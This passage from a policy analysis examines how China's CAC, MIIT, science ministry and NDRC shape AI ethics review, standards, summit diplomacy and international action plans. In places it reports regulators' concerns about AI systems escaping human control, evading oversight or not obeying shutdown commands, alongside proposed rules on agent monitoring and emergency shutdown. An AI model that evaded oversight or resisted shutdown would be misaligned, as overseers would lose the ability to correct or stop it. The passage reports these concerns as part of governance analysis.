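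The same document calls innovation the "first priority" of AI policy and lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. Both points could easily appear in an industry ministry's paper or an ambassador's speech. Sheehan and Singer concluded from version 2.0 that China gave development more weight than risk in words and in practice, and version 3.0 does not reverse that order.

### Which of this is binding?

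| Instrument | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | AI safety and development in general | Binding since January 2026 |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Content, assessment and filing | Binding |
| Rules on human-like AI services, April 2026 | Emotional dependence, privacy and child protection | Binding |
| Standards on agents and human-like services | Detailed security requirements | Mandatory once issued; in drafting in spring 2026 |
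| AI Safety Governance Framework, all versions | Wide range of risks, including catastrophic ones | Guidance |

The framework can still matter in practice. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), described version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Some of the framework's ideas also become standards quickly. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

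Much of the next round of standards will come from TC260's Working Group 9, which covers AI security. TC260 formally set up the group at a meeting in Zhuhai that ended on 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. Its 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards by its second meeting of the year, in May.

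Two of WG9's planned standards would be mandatory. One sets requirements for human-like AI services and is expected in April 2027. The other, which the CAC proposed and China Mobile is drafting, covers agents on phones, computers and cloud services. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, monitoring of agents' actions and a way to shut agents down in an emergency. Some participants objected that the technology is immature, that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent" and that early rules could hold back innovation. If the standard is adopted despite these objections, addressing some of the framework's concerns about control will become mandatory.

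### Wuzhen, the CAC's own venue

The CAC has hosted the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province, since 2014. On 12 July 2022 the conference became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. The World Internet Conference (2026) lists the founders as CNCERT, China's internet domain registry, Alibaba, Tencent, a Zhejiang research laboratory and the GSMA, a global association of mobile operators. No foreign government was among them, so the conference cannot commit governments to anything. WAICO, by contrast, is an organisation that states join by agreement. The conference's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the CAC.

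It can, however, bring foreign experts into the drafting of Chinese reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-leads the safety programme of its AI committee. In March 2026 the committee held a symposium on the risks of frontier AI, led by Zeng Yi, a researcher who had earlier promoted the Foreign Ministry's ethics paper. Experts from the OECD, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization discussed the outline of a planned report with people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. Xue Lan spoke as an adviser to the committee, so the CAC's platform draws on some of the same scholars as the MFA and MOST.

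The conference released that report, on frontier AI risks and the gaps in governing them, at its summit of 2–5 November 2026, and plans to publish one every year. About 1,800 people from 138 countries and regions attended the summit, while officials from nearly 20 countries attended the ministerial meeting on AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). A new initiative on open AI contained 18 proposals under four headings, which Xia (2026) lists in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕*: openness and development; security and trustworthiness; dialogue and governance; and mutual benefit and inclusiveness.

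Premier Li Qiang opened the Wuzhen summit. He promised to respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns, opposed a "digital iron curtain" and offered poorer countries help with digital infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026). Days earlier, the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft still exhibited at Wuzhen, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

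The summit's theme was open source, which is in some tension with the CAC's own safety work. Version 3.0 of the framework, published seven weeks earlier, notes that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot then repair every copy. People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026) reports that Wang Jian, who heads Zhejiang Lab, acknowledged at Wuzhen that the open-source community still has to balance sharing against risk. But the summit overwhelmingly promoted open models as a benefit to poorer countries. Differences between ministries therefore cannot fully explain why China both warns about AI and spreads it, because the work of a single agency includes both. The leadership may have chosen the theme, though, since promoting Chinese open models is national policy.

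The CAC had already used Wuzhen for its own diplomacy in November 2024, when it published a Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative there. The initiative encourages data to move between countries while accepting each government's right to regulate it, and opposes restrictions that single out particular countries or companies without evidence. These positions would protect both China's data controls at home and Chinese companies operating abroad.

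### What does the CAC want from international rules?

The internet regulator wants other governments to accept that each state has authority over the information in its territory. China's data initiative and its 2023 AI initiative both contain this principle. Wang traces the language to China's long-standing position on the internet. In her view, it makes state authority the first source of rules for services that cross borders, ahead of international human rights standards, and leaves little room for civil society. Governments with no interest in censorship may also like the principle because it confirms their right to regulate American and Chinese companies.

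The CAC also appears to want recognition for its way of regulating. It has published an official English text of every version of the framework, and SESEC judged the first version well suited to use by other countries. After version 2.0 appeared, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing called Chinese practice on labelling and governance guidelines "a China solution" for the world in China Daily. Speakers at Wuzhen in 2026 made a similar case. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Stanford fellow who called China's habit of revising its rules step by step a useful reference for other countries. A second new TC260 group is studying international cybersecurity standards and will help prepare Chinese proposals for them.

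Recognition is a modest goal, and the framework is probably written more for Chinese readers than foreign ones. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly met. At the UN, China presented the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative instead. Sheehan and Singer read the framework as a way to lead by example, and see no sign that it lays the groundwork for a specific international agreement.

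The CAC has had little practice at negotiating with foreign governments. Sheehan describes it as focused on the Party, ideology and domestic affairs. It dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, but to his knowledge it has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. China has also usually left diplomacy to state bodies, and the CAC belongs partly to the Party. Its propaganda work may be a further obstacle, since a foreign AI safety institute does no similar work and might be wary of appearing to endorse it.

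The CAC therefore tends to take part in international talks alongside other Chinese agencies. It sent officials to the talks with the United States in 2024 and Britain in 2025, but did not lead either delegation. In 2025 Geopolitechs expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic rules and let WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, represent China internationally. Version 3.0 is consistent with that forecast, because it lists WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety.

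### Is it mainly political control?

Critics can reasonably object that what the CAC calls AI safety is mostly censorship. The binding rules support this objection, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect content control to stop being the main driver of such rules. The framework's more alarming passages, on weapons and on AI escaping control, lack comparable enforcement.

The controls can also carry over to systems built abroad on Chinese models. Wang cites a China Media Project study in which a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen model repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) praises what appears to be the same project, a system called Sunflower that advises farmers in local languages, as an example of what open Chinese AI can do for Africa. Both accounts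 could be accurate. Developers in Uganda chose Qwen because it was cheap, easy to adapt and good at Ugandan languages, and their system may have inherited Qwen's political slant as well.

However, censorship does not explain all of the CAC's current work, such as the rules on emotional dependence or the proposed shutdown requirement for agents. Keeping weapons data out of training sets or stopping an agent from attacking a hospital's network also does little to protect the Party from criticism. Sheehan thinks the CAC's shift toward these concerns is real and dates it to roughly the past two years. Political control and safety also overlap, because a Party that wants to control society has its own reasons to fear an uncontrollable AI system.

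The CAC has therefore probably taken on new concerns without changing which ones come first. This makes its experience of testing models valuable to foreign governments but awkward for them to use. They could adopt its methods for checking whether an agent obeys a shutdown command, but would have much less use for its list of forbidden political answers. The CAC runs both kinds of work through the same standards committee.

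## What do the science and industry ministries want from international AI rules?

MOST, the science ministry, did much of China's early work on AI principles, before the CAC regulated its first algorithm. It was probably the lead author of the State Council's 2017 AI plan and, according to Sheehan, definitely led its implementation. MIIT, the industry ministry, has since taken over a large part of MOST's domestic role, but MOST still speaks for China at some prominent international meetings.

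The two ministries' aims have to be inferred from their domestic rules, the institutes they run and what their officials say abroad. MOST appears to favour broad ethical principles that leave researchers and companies to supervise themselves. MIIT mainly wants standards that help Chinese companies use AI and sell it.

### The science ministry's early lead

The 2017 plan is best known for its goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. It also called for a first set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, and for China to take an active part in governing AI globally.

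The expert committee that MOST set up in 2019 published eight governance principles that June: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms were meant to apply at every stage from research to everyday use.

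Some of this wording later appeared in documents for foreign readers. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for "agile governance" and for AI to remain under human control. It also calls on governments to put "ethics first", a phrase from China's 2022 national guidelines on science ethics, which MOST published in draft in 2021. An international plan that MIIT helped produce in July 2026 again calls for agile governance and for ethics throughout the life cycle.

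These shared phrases support Sheehan's view that the committee's principles influenced China's diplomacy, but they do not show that MOST drafted the diplomatic texts. Officials in other agencies could easily have picked up the phrases, and some of the phrases did not originate in China. The World Economic Forum, for example, was promoting "agile governance" in 2018.

In early 2022, Sheehan described three approaches to governing AI in China. The CAC wrote binding rules for algorithms, an MIIT institute worked on testing and certification, and MOST relied on principles and on ethics committees inside companies and laboratories. Sheehan called MOST's approach the lightest of the three and compared it to the AI principles of UNESCO and the OECD. He also thought it was out of step with the government's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology companies.

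The three approaches soon mixed. In its 2021 three-year road map for governing algorithms, the CAC mentioned trustworthy algorithms and asked companies to set up ethics committees. Sheehan thinks MIIT and MOST probably asked for those additions. If so, the road map is rare public evidence of bargaining between the agencies, with each ministry getting a reference to its favoured project in a document the CAC controlled.

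MOST's preference for principles suited international work. Foreign governments can endorse a statement about fairness or human control without changing their laws, and scientists can discuss it without negotiating for their countries. Such principles also require little of China. MOST has good reason to prefer such rules because its main tasks are funding research and catching up in technology, although no MOST document gives that as the motive.

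### How MIIT took over the ethics rules

The 2023 reorganisation made MOST the office of a Party commission, moved its industrial planning to MIIT, and removed side duties such as agricultural research. MOST kept national science strategy, reform of the research system, and plans for "chokepoint" technologies, which China needs but cannot yet make for itself. People in China told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", referring to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sheehan is unsure how far the comparison holds, because MOST has a more direct role than OSTP in handing out research money.

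MOST has since been less involved in domestic AI rules. It was not among the eight agencies that issued a plan for AI in manufacturing in January 2026. CSET's translation of the plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), lists MIIT first, ahead of the CAC and the NDRC.

The clearest case is ethics review, which MOST started. In July 2021 it called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up review committees. The 2022 guidelines made this national policy, and trial measures in 2023 set a procedure for all fields of science. But MIIT was the lead agency when the government drafted separate measures for AI in August 2025, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. MIIT and nine other agencies issued the final version on 3 April 2026.

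Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a translation. For a company that wants to develop a new AI system with possible ethical risks, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The project's leader applies to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application covers the algorithm, the data, the expected uses, the ethical risks and an emergency plan.
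2. At least five members of the committee meet to consider it, and they normally decide within 30 days. They look at benefits to people, fairness, reliability and user control, transparency, traceability and privacy.
3. If the project is on a national list of higher-risk activities, the authorities arrange for a group of experts to check the committee's opinion. That takes up to another 30 days.
4. The committee makes the final decision. It then reviews the project again, generally at least once a year, or every six months if the project is on the list.

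Low-risk projects can go through a shorter procedure with two reviewers.

MOST still does some of this work. It draws up the list of higher-risk activities with MIIT, and the AI measures take much of their procedure from the 2023 measures. The government has not explained why MIIT took the lead. The most likely reason is that companies do much of China's AI development and MIIT already oversees their industry, especially since the reorganisation. The ministries may also have competed for control, but there is no public evidence of this.

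The resulting measures clearly reflect industrial priorities. They promise training, testing tools and extra help for small companies, and Geopolitechs considers this mix of review and support their most distinctive feature. Unlike the CAC's generative AI rules, they also cover research and development, so a committee could in principle stop a risky project before there is any product. Their weakness is that a committee inside the organisation proposing the project usually makes the first decision. The review criteria also do not name any dangerous capability that would require work to stop.

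MIIT began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in May 2026. The programme started in provinces that already host national pilot zones for the industrial use of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). MIIT is therefore trying out ethics review where it most wants companies to adopt AI.

### What the industry ministry is after

MIIT's priorities at home are fairly easy to establish. In June 2025 its minister, Li Lecheng, held a leadership meeting to carry out instructions on AI that Xi Jinping had given in April. As the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* reports, the ministry planned to:

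- increase the supply of computing power and build better industrial datasets;
- speed up the use of large models in manufacturing;
- write technical standards for the different parts of the AI industry;
- support specialised AI companies with tax incentives, investment and open-source platforms.

The meeting also discussed safeguards, including ethics rules, oversight of technological risks and ways to detect deepfakes. MIIT wanted to build these into development from the start. On this view, safety is partly a matter of product quality, because a factory will not rely on a model that fails unpredictably. This concern is narrower than the worry in the latest version of TC260's framework that systems could escape human control.

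MIIT's domestic work on technical standards also serves its interests abroad. A technical standard specifies how to build or test a product, and a company whose product already meets the standard a foreign buyer requires has an advantage over one that must redesign. Xin Guobin, a vice minister, said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). It is unclear from that total alone how many of them concern safety, or whether anyone outside China uses them. The ethics measures also require officials to promote international standards, so MIIT has a mandate to take this work abroad.

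MIIT officials are also more inclined than others to talk about markets. At the November 2023 briefing where the CAC's Gao Lin criticised barriers to China's AI development, the MIIT speaker was Liu Bochao, a deputy head of its science and technology department. According to a transcript of Chinese television coverage published by Geopolitechs, Liu described China as the world's largest consumer market and the largest market for industrial applications, and hoped for deeper cooperation with the United States on AI technology. Xi and President Biden had agreed to start an AI dialogue earlier that month, which gave Liu a reason to be friendly. The two speakers may therefore have differed in tone because they had divided up the messages, not because their agencies disagreed.

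MIIT's largest recent step abroad was the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) says that MIIT guided the release jointly with unnamed "relevant parties". The plan places itself within the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact. It asks countries, in line with their national conditions, to grade risks, keep governance agile and build cooperation along industrial supply chains.

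MIIT promised to carry out the plan with international organisations and to focus on helping developing countries. It also wants developers to share tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy or reduce bias. Xinhua's account doesn't mention frontier models or loss of control.

Much of this overlaps with the position of the Foreign Ministry, which also favours the UN, rules that allow for national conditions, and help for poorer countries. The points about supply chains, sharing technical tools and having companies settle who is responsible for what are more industrial. These would help Chinese companies export AI, because customers will want to know who is liable when a system built from several firms' products goes wrong.

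The NDRC issued its own international plan for AI cooperation on the same day as MIIT's, according to a headline carried by the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Two plans at one conference could mean that the agencies were competing for attention, or that someone had given each a separate part of the job.

### Research institutes and company promises

MIIT does much of its technical work through affiliated institutes. The most important for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests and certifies products. Another, the China Centre for Information Industry Development (CCID), advises on industrial policy. Both belong to the CnAISDA network.

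In July 2021 CAICT and a laboratory at the online retailer JD published China's first white paper on "trustworthy AI". Sheehan noted that its definition of the term was very close to American and European ones. Calero found that it gave specific tasks to companies and outside evaluators, and that it suggested insurers could help pay for losses from AI accidents.

By that November CAICT, working with the government-sponsored AI Industry Alliance, had issued its first certificates, for facial recognition systems. Sheehan thought that rigorous certification might push companies to make their systems easier to understand, but that certification might instead become a way for a well-connected institute to collect fees.

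The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) may compete for influence, but in practice the CAC depends on technical work from MIIT's institutes. The CAC's rules require companies to explain how their algorithms work, and someone with technical expertise has to decide what counts as an adequate explanation and how to test for it. MIIT also co-signs the CAC's AI regulations.

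CAICT's alliance has also produced the main safety promises by Chinese AI companies. In December 2024 it published commitments signed by 17 firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as closely modelled on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries had made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. The Seoul signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

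The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments directly in 2024. Two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before the Paris summit in February 2025, when the organisers updated the list of signatories without announcing it, according to Geopolitechs.

A new version of the alliance's commitments came out at WAIC in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name. It put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign it, for unknown reasons.

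So far the promises have had little visible effect. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also found uneven compliance among foreign signatories. An industry alliance cannot fine a company that ignores a voluntary pledge. The commitments require little of Chinese firms, but they are still useful to MIIT because they let those firms show foreign customers and governments that they accept roughly the same principles as their competitors.

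The authorities may be moving towards harder tests. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that they had begun building a safety benchmark for large models, apparently with MIIT's involvement. The benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, where a model makes up facts. These everyday faults worry business customers, so addressing them would fit MIIT's priorities well.

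### BRICS and the ITU

Two international settings suit MIIT better than a summit on AI safety. One is BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, where MIIT represents China at meetings of industry ministers. At the BRICS summit in October 2024, Xi announced that China had set up a China–BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation, and offered to work with the other members so that they could share in AI's benefits. Such cooperation can lead to training, joint projects and customers for Chinese firms without requiring members to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

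The other is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, where MIIT represents the Chinese government. Governments are members of the ITU, but companies and research institutes can also join its technical groups and propose standards. The standards are voluntary, although governments can write them into their laws and purchasing rules.

In 2019, before ChatGPT appeared, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights groups worried that the proposals would make intrusive systems look normal, especially in countries with weak privacy laws. An ITU standard that resembled the companies' own products would make those products easier to sell. Standards work at the ITU lets MIIT promote its companies while taking part in the UN system that Chinese diplomats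 want at the centre of AI governance.

### Whom did China send to the AI summits?

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. Observers sometimes read China's delegations to these summits as a sign of which agency is gaining the most influence within China.

| Summit | China's lead representative | Position | China and the main statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui | Vice minister, MOST | Signed the declaration |
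| Seoul, May 2024 | Not named in the British or Japanese official records | Attended the ministers' sessions | Did not join the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing | Vice premier and Xi's special representative | Signed the declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang | Vice minister, MOST | Endorsed the declaration |

Wu, a former AI scientist, was a natural choice for the Bletchley summit, which focused on the risks of frontier AI. But he was also interested in AI's potential. A few months earlier, he had told a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring about a new industrial revolution, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

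Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" countries for the senior meeting on the second day, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph. MOST said the next day that he had attended the meeting after all (The Japan Times, 2023).

China's participation in the Seoul summit was also limited. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts invited China to the ministers' day but not to the leaders' session. The UK government's official participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes China among the governments, as well as Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

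At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU adopted a ministers' statement without China. They agreed to work on defining "severe risk", which would include models finding ways to evade human oversight, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Japanese government's record confirms that China attended the ministers' sessions. China's reasons for not joining the statement are not public.

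Official Chinese sources show that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China in Paris, although published accounts differ. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 7 February 2025 that he would attend (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) then reported his speech and showed him in the leaders' group photograph on 11 February.

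Two other people may have caused the confusion. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who no longer held government office, also debated open-source AI with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Paris. Ding Xuexiang, another vice premier, had warned about unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos a few weeks earlier.

Zhang oversees industry, so his attendance could mean that power had moved from MOST to MIIT. But it could also reflect the summit's theme, since Chinese participants told Geopolitechs that Paris was much more about development and innovation than earlier meetings had been. That would make an industrial leader a sensible choice.

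But the invitation explains Zhang's rank at least as well. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute in 2023, whereas France invited them early and at leaders' level. China sent a vice minister to the British summit and a Politburo member to the French one. Zhang also went as Xi's personal representative, so he was not there to speak for MIIT.

The New Delhi summit makes the other two explanations less likely. It was about spreading the benefits of AI, and its declaration covered economic growth, skills and wider access to AI resources. If China matched its delegates to the theme, or if MIIT had replaced MOST as the main public representative of Chinese AI policy, we would expect China to have sent an industry official. But it sent Chen, a vice minister from MOST. According to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that advises the Foreign Ministry,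 he addressed the plenary on 19 February 2026 and presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and China's achievements in AI.

India had formally invited China, so a snub like the one at Bletchley cannot explain Chen's lower rank. Tense relations, which the two countries were only beginning to repair, could have kept a more senior leader at home. So could Chinese New Year, which overlapped with the summit. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent".

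The invitation and relations with the host therefore probably decided how senior a delegate China sent. They do not explain why the vice ministers came from MOST both times. China may have chosen MOST out of habit, since the ministry is responsible for international scientific cooperation and had already sent someone to the first summit. With only three named delegates, any pattern could be a coincidence. The New Delhi delegation does show that MOST could lose control of AI rules at home and still represent China abroad.

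## How did the economic planning agency become the coordinator?

At home, MOST has reportedly lost the job of coordinating AI policy to the NDRC, in addition to its losses in ethics review. MOST had taken the lead in coordinating the 2017 AI plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Sheehan writes that China's top leaders apparently gave the NDRC the coordinating role after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They never announced it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from indirect signs.

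### Why the planners?

The NDRC has the same formal rank as a ministry, but in practice it is stronger than most ministries. Sheehan describes it as a "super ministry" that attracts talented officials and has a large say over funding. Asia Society notes that the NDRC can step in over MOFCOM in sensitive cases involving technology or foreign capital, even when MOFCOM started the case.

The NDRC also has unusually good connections. Its former head, He Lifeng, runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs with Premier Li Qiang as his deputy. The CAC is itself the office of the cyberspace commission, but the NDRC is not the office of the economic commission, so its access depends more on personal ties, which could weaken when He Lifeng leaves.

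Before 2023 the NDRC's work on AI was mostly about hardware. It promoted "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a project to build data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, for users on the east coast. That project has since grown into a planned national computing network.

ChatGPT came out just after a two-year crackdown on Chinese technology companies, and it made China's gap with the United States look alarming. According to Sheehan, China's leaders then reconsidered how much to control these companies and how much to encourage them, and brought in the NDRC as part of that change. If he is right, they deliberately chose a coordinator biased towards growth.

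### What is the evidence?

The NDRC has been the second-listed signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, according to Sheehan. This is limited evidence of its influence, because any co-signer can delay a document and the listing order varies. On the January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing, the NDRC was listed after both MIIT and the CAC.

DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on a proposed AI law notes that the government significantly revised its generative AI rules between the draft and the final version, which took effect in August 2023. The timing suggests that the NDRC may have pressed for some of the changes, but there is no public evidence that it did.

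SCMP's *China's 'two sessions' 2024* reported that the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, visited Baidu, Zhipu and several other AI developers in Beijing in early 2024. Zheng was due to report on the economy at China's annual legislative meetings shortly afterward, and an economic planner might have made the same visits without any special responsibility for AI.

AI Plus provides much firmer evidence. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set out the programme that August and instructed the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination". It is addressed to every province and ministry. Coordinating the programme is a large job because it covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Its supporting measures include AI legislation, security assessments and risk-monitoring systems. The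 NDRC therefore has a published mandate that touches on safety, even though its wider coordinating role remains unofficial.

That mandate covers only carrying out one programme and does not let the NDRC overrule another ministry. A State Council document also cannot bind the Party's cyberspace commission, which the CAC staffs.

The choice of speakers is another sign of the NDRC's coordinating role. In July and November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, spoke publicly about AI legislation, deepfakes and international safety standards, topics that planning officials would not normally explain.

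### How well does it work?

Sheehan could not establish how the NDRC coordinates the ministries, or how effectively. He had heard that one of its vice chairs leads a working group drawn from across the government, but could not confirm it. Asia Society reports that a leading group on the semiconductor industry has its office at the NDRC, and that Huang Ru, a microelectronics expert and NDRC vice chair, manages an AI organisation within it. Sheehan and Asia Society may each be describing part of the same arrangement, although neither makes the connection.

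Asia Society also says that the NDRC appears to rely on task forces, borrowing staff from other ministries and from local planning commissions. This would suit an agency that cannot give orders to ministries of equal rank, because the borrowed officials bring their ministries' knowledge and can take decisions back to them. It would also leave the NDRC dependent on other bodies for expertise. Asia Society judges that the NDRC is not primarily a technical agency, and that it concentrates on data centres and industrial policy rather than the safety of frontier models.

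Much of what the NDRC calls coordination is about preventing waste. In August 2025 another official from its innovation department, Zhang Kailin, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and "follow-the-crowd" behaviour in AI, according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*. Xi had warned a month earlier against excessive AI investment by local governments. Fortune's *China warns against disorderly competition AI race* (2025) linked both warnings to electric vehicles, where too many factories had helped push prices down across the economy. Keeping provinces from building duplicate data centres takes coordination, but it does little to settle a disagreement between the CAC and MIIT about how to test a model.

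Even in its economic work, the NDRC can take over a subject from another agency and still struggle to get companies to cooperate. The National Data Administration, set up under the NDRC in 2023, is meant to make data easier to share and trade so that more companies can use it. It took over some powers from the CAC, which had previously led on data, mainly by regulating it. Its first director also came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. According to Asia Society, large technology firms have reportedly resisted early efforts to list the data they hold, because they want to protect its commercial value.

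### Taking AI Plus abroad

International cooperation was one of the six fields of AI Plus from the start. The 2025 document calls AI an "international public good", supports the UN as the main channel for governing it, and promises to help developing countries build AI capabilities. A month later, on 23 September, Premier Li Qiang presented an international version of AI Plus in New York, at a meeting on China's Global Development Initiative (China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation*, 2025).

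The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not name the agency that drafted it. It invites countries to run five "campaigns", for public well-being, scientific progress, industry, culture and training. Its examples include telemedicine for remote areas, faster drug research and digital restoration of cultural treasures. It does not commit China to any spending or specific projects.

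The domestic AI Plus programme includes a field on governance, which calls for more AI in policing, internet control and national security. None of the five campaigns in the international version covers these uses. The drafters may have expected foreign governments to find them alarming, or may have chosen themes that suited a development meeting.

The initiative contains almost nothing on risk. Its introduction expresses hope that development and security will "reinforce each other", and the campaigns do not mention misuse, testing or human control. The domestic document covers risk only slightly more. It has a short passage on opaque model reasoning, hallucinations and biased algorithms, and calls for risk warnings and emergency response, but leaves out loss of control. TC260's second framework, which gives much more weight to risk, was published between the two.

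The NDRC put its own name to the next step. On 17 July 2026 it released the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan at WAIC, which it co-hosts. Other government departments issued the plan with it, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The full text, published by Yicai, contains eight actions:

1. **Data:** set up secure channels for moving data across borders in some fields, and build shared datasets in many languages.
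2. **Computing power:** offer affordable computing services to developing countries, and jointly build facilities that run on green energy.
3. **Open source:** share models, algorithms and tools, and help countries adapt open models to local needs.
4. **Applications:** set up industrial partnerships under AI Plus, including for AI agents.
5. **Skills:** train specialists together, agree on professional qualifications, and deal with the effects of AI on jobs.
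6. **Rules and standards:** write international standards and make national ones compatible.
7. **Safety governance:** share information on cyber threats, cooperate in emergencies and prevent misuse.
8. **AI for good:** develop common ethical principles and remove racism and other bias from algorithms.

The first five are attractive to a government with few data centres and no large AI company of its own, because computing power is expensive and foreign developers rarely collect the data a model needs to work well in local languages. The plan does not specify how much computing power China will provide, who will pay for it or when it will arrive, so it is more a list of options than a firm commitment. The offer may also win lasting customers for Chinese technology.

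Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a to-do list for WAICO, which was founded alongside the plan's release, although the plan does not mention the organisation. That would explain why the plan has no budget or timetable, since WAICO's members would have to agree on those.

One of the plan's eight actions covers safety, and most of the dangers it names are familiar. The plan promises research to make AI more explainable and transparent, and an open platform for sharing good practice. It includes "controllable and trustworthy" AI as a general ethical principle, but does not discuss frontier models or systems that escape human control. Sharing information about cyber threats is the most practical of its safety proposals, because governments already do this for ordinary software.

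The plan also overlaps with MIIT's ethics plan from the same conference, since both cover ethics and the sharing of technical tools. If the NDRC firmly controlled China's AI diplomacy, there would probably be a single plan or a clearer division of subjects. But Chinese agencies often publish parallel documents, and MIIT may have been one of the unnamed departments behind the NDRC's plan.

Alongside the plan, the NDRC published *AI from China Benefits the World*, its yearly collection of cooperation cases. The 2026 edition, the third, has ten stories and covers more countries and uses than the earlier ones, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) adds that the new edition puts more emphasis on using AI for good. The collections show which projects the NDRC wants foreigners to notice,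 but they are poor evidence of how Chinese AI projects usually turn out, because the NDRC both promotes the programme and chooses the stories.

### A law and life-cycle standards

Ten days before WAIC, Wang Ruomeng set out the NDRC's approach to the AI industry for 2026–2030, the period of China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Yicai's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业"十五五"五大工作思路* (2026) lists five priorities: domestic innovation, practical applications, cooperation within the industry, international openness and, last, safety. The risks Wang named were data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks. The NDRC also promised to use AI first in dangerous, dirty and exhausting jobs, one of several signs that the planners take its effects on employment seriously.

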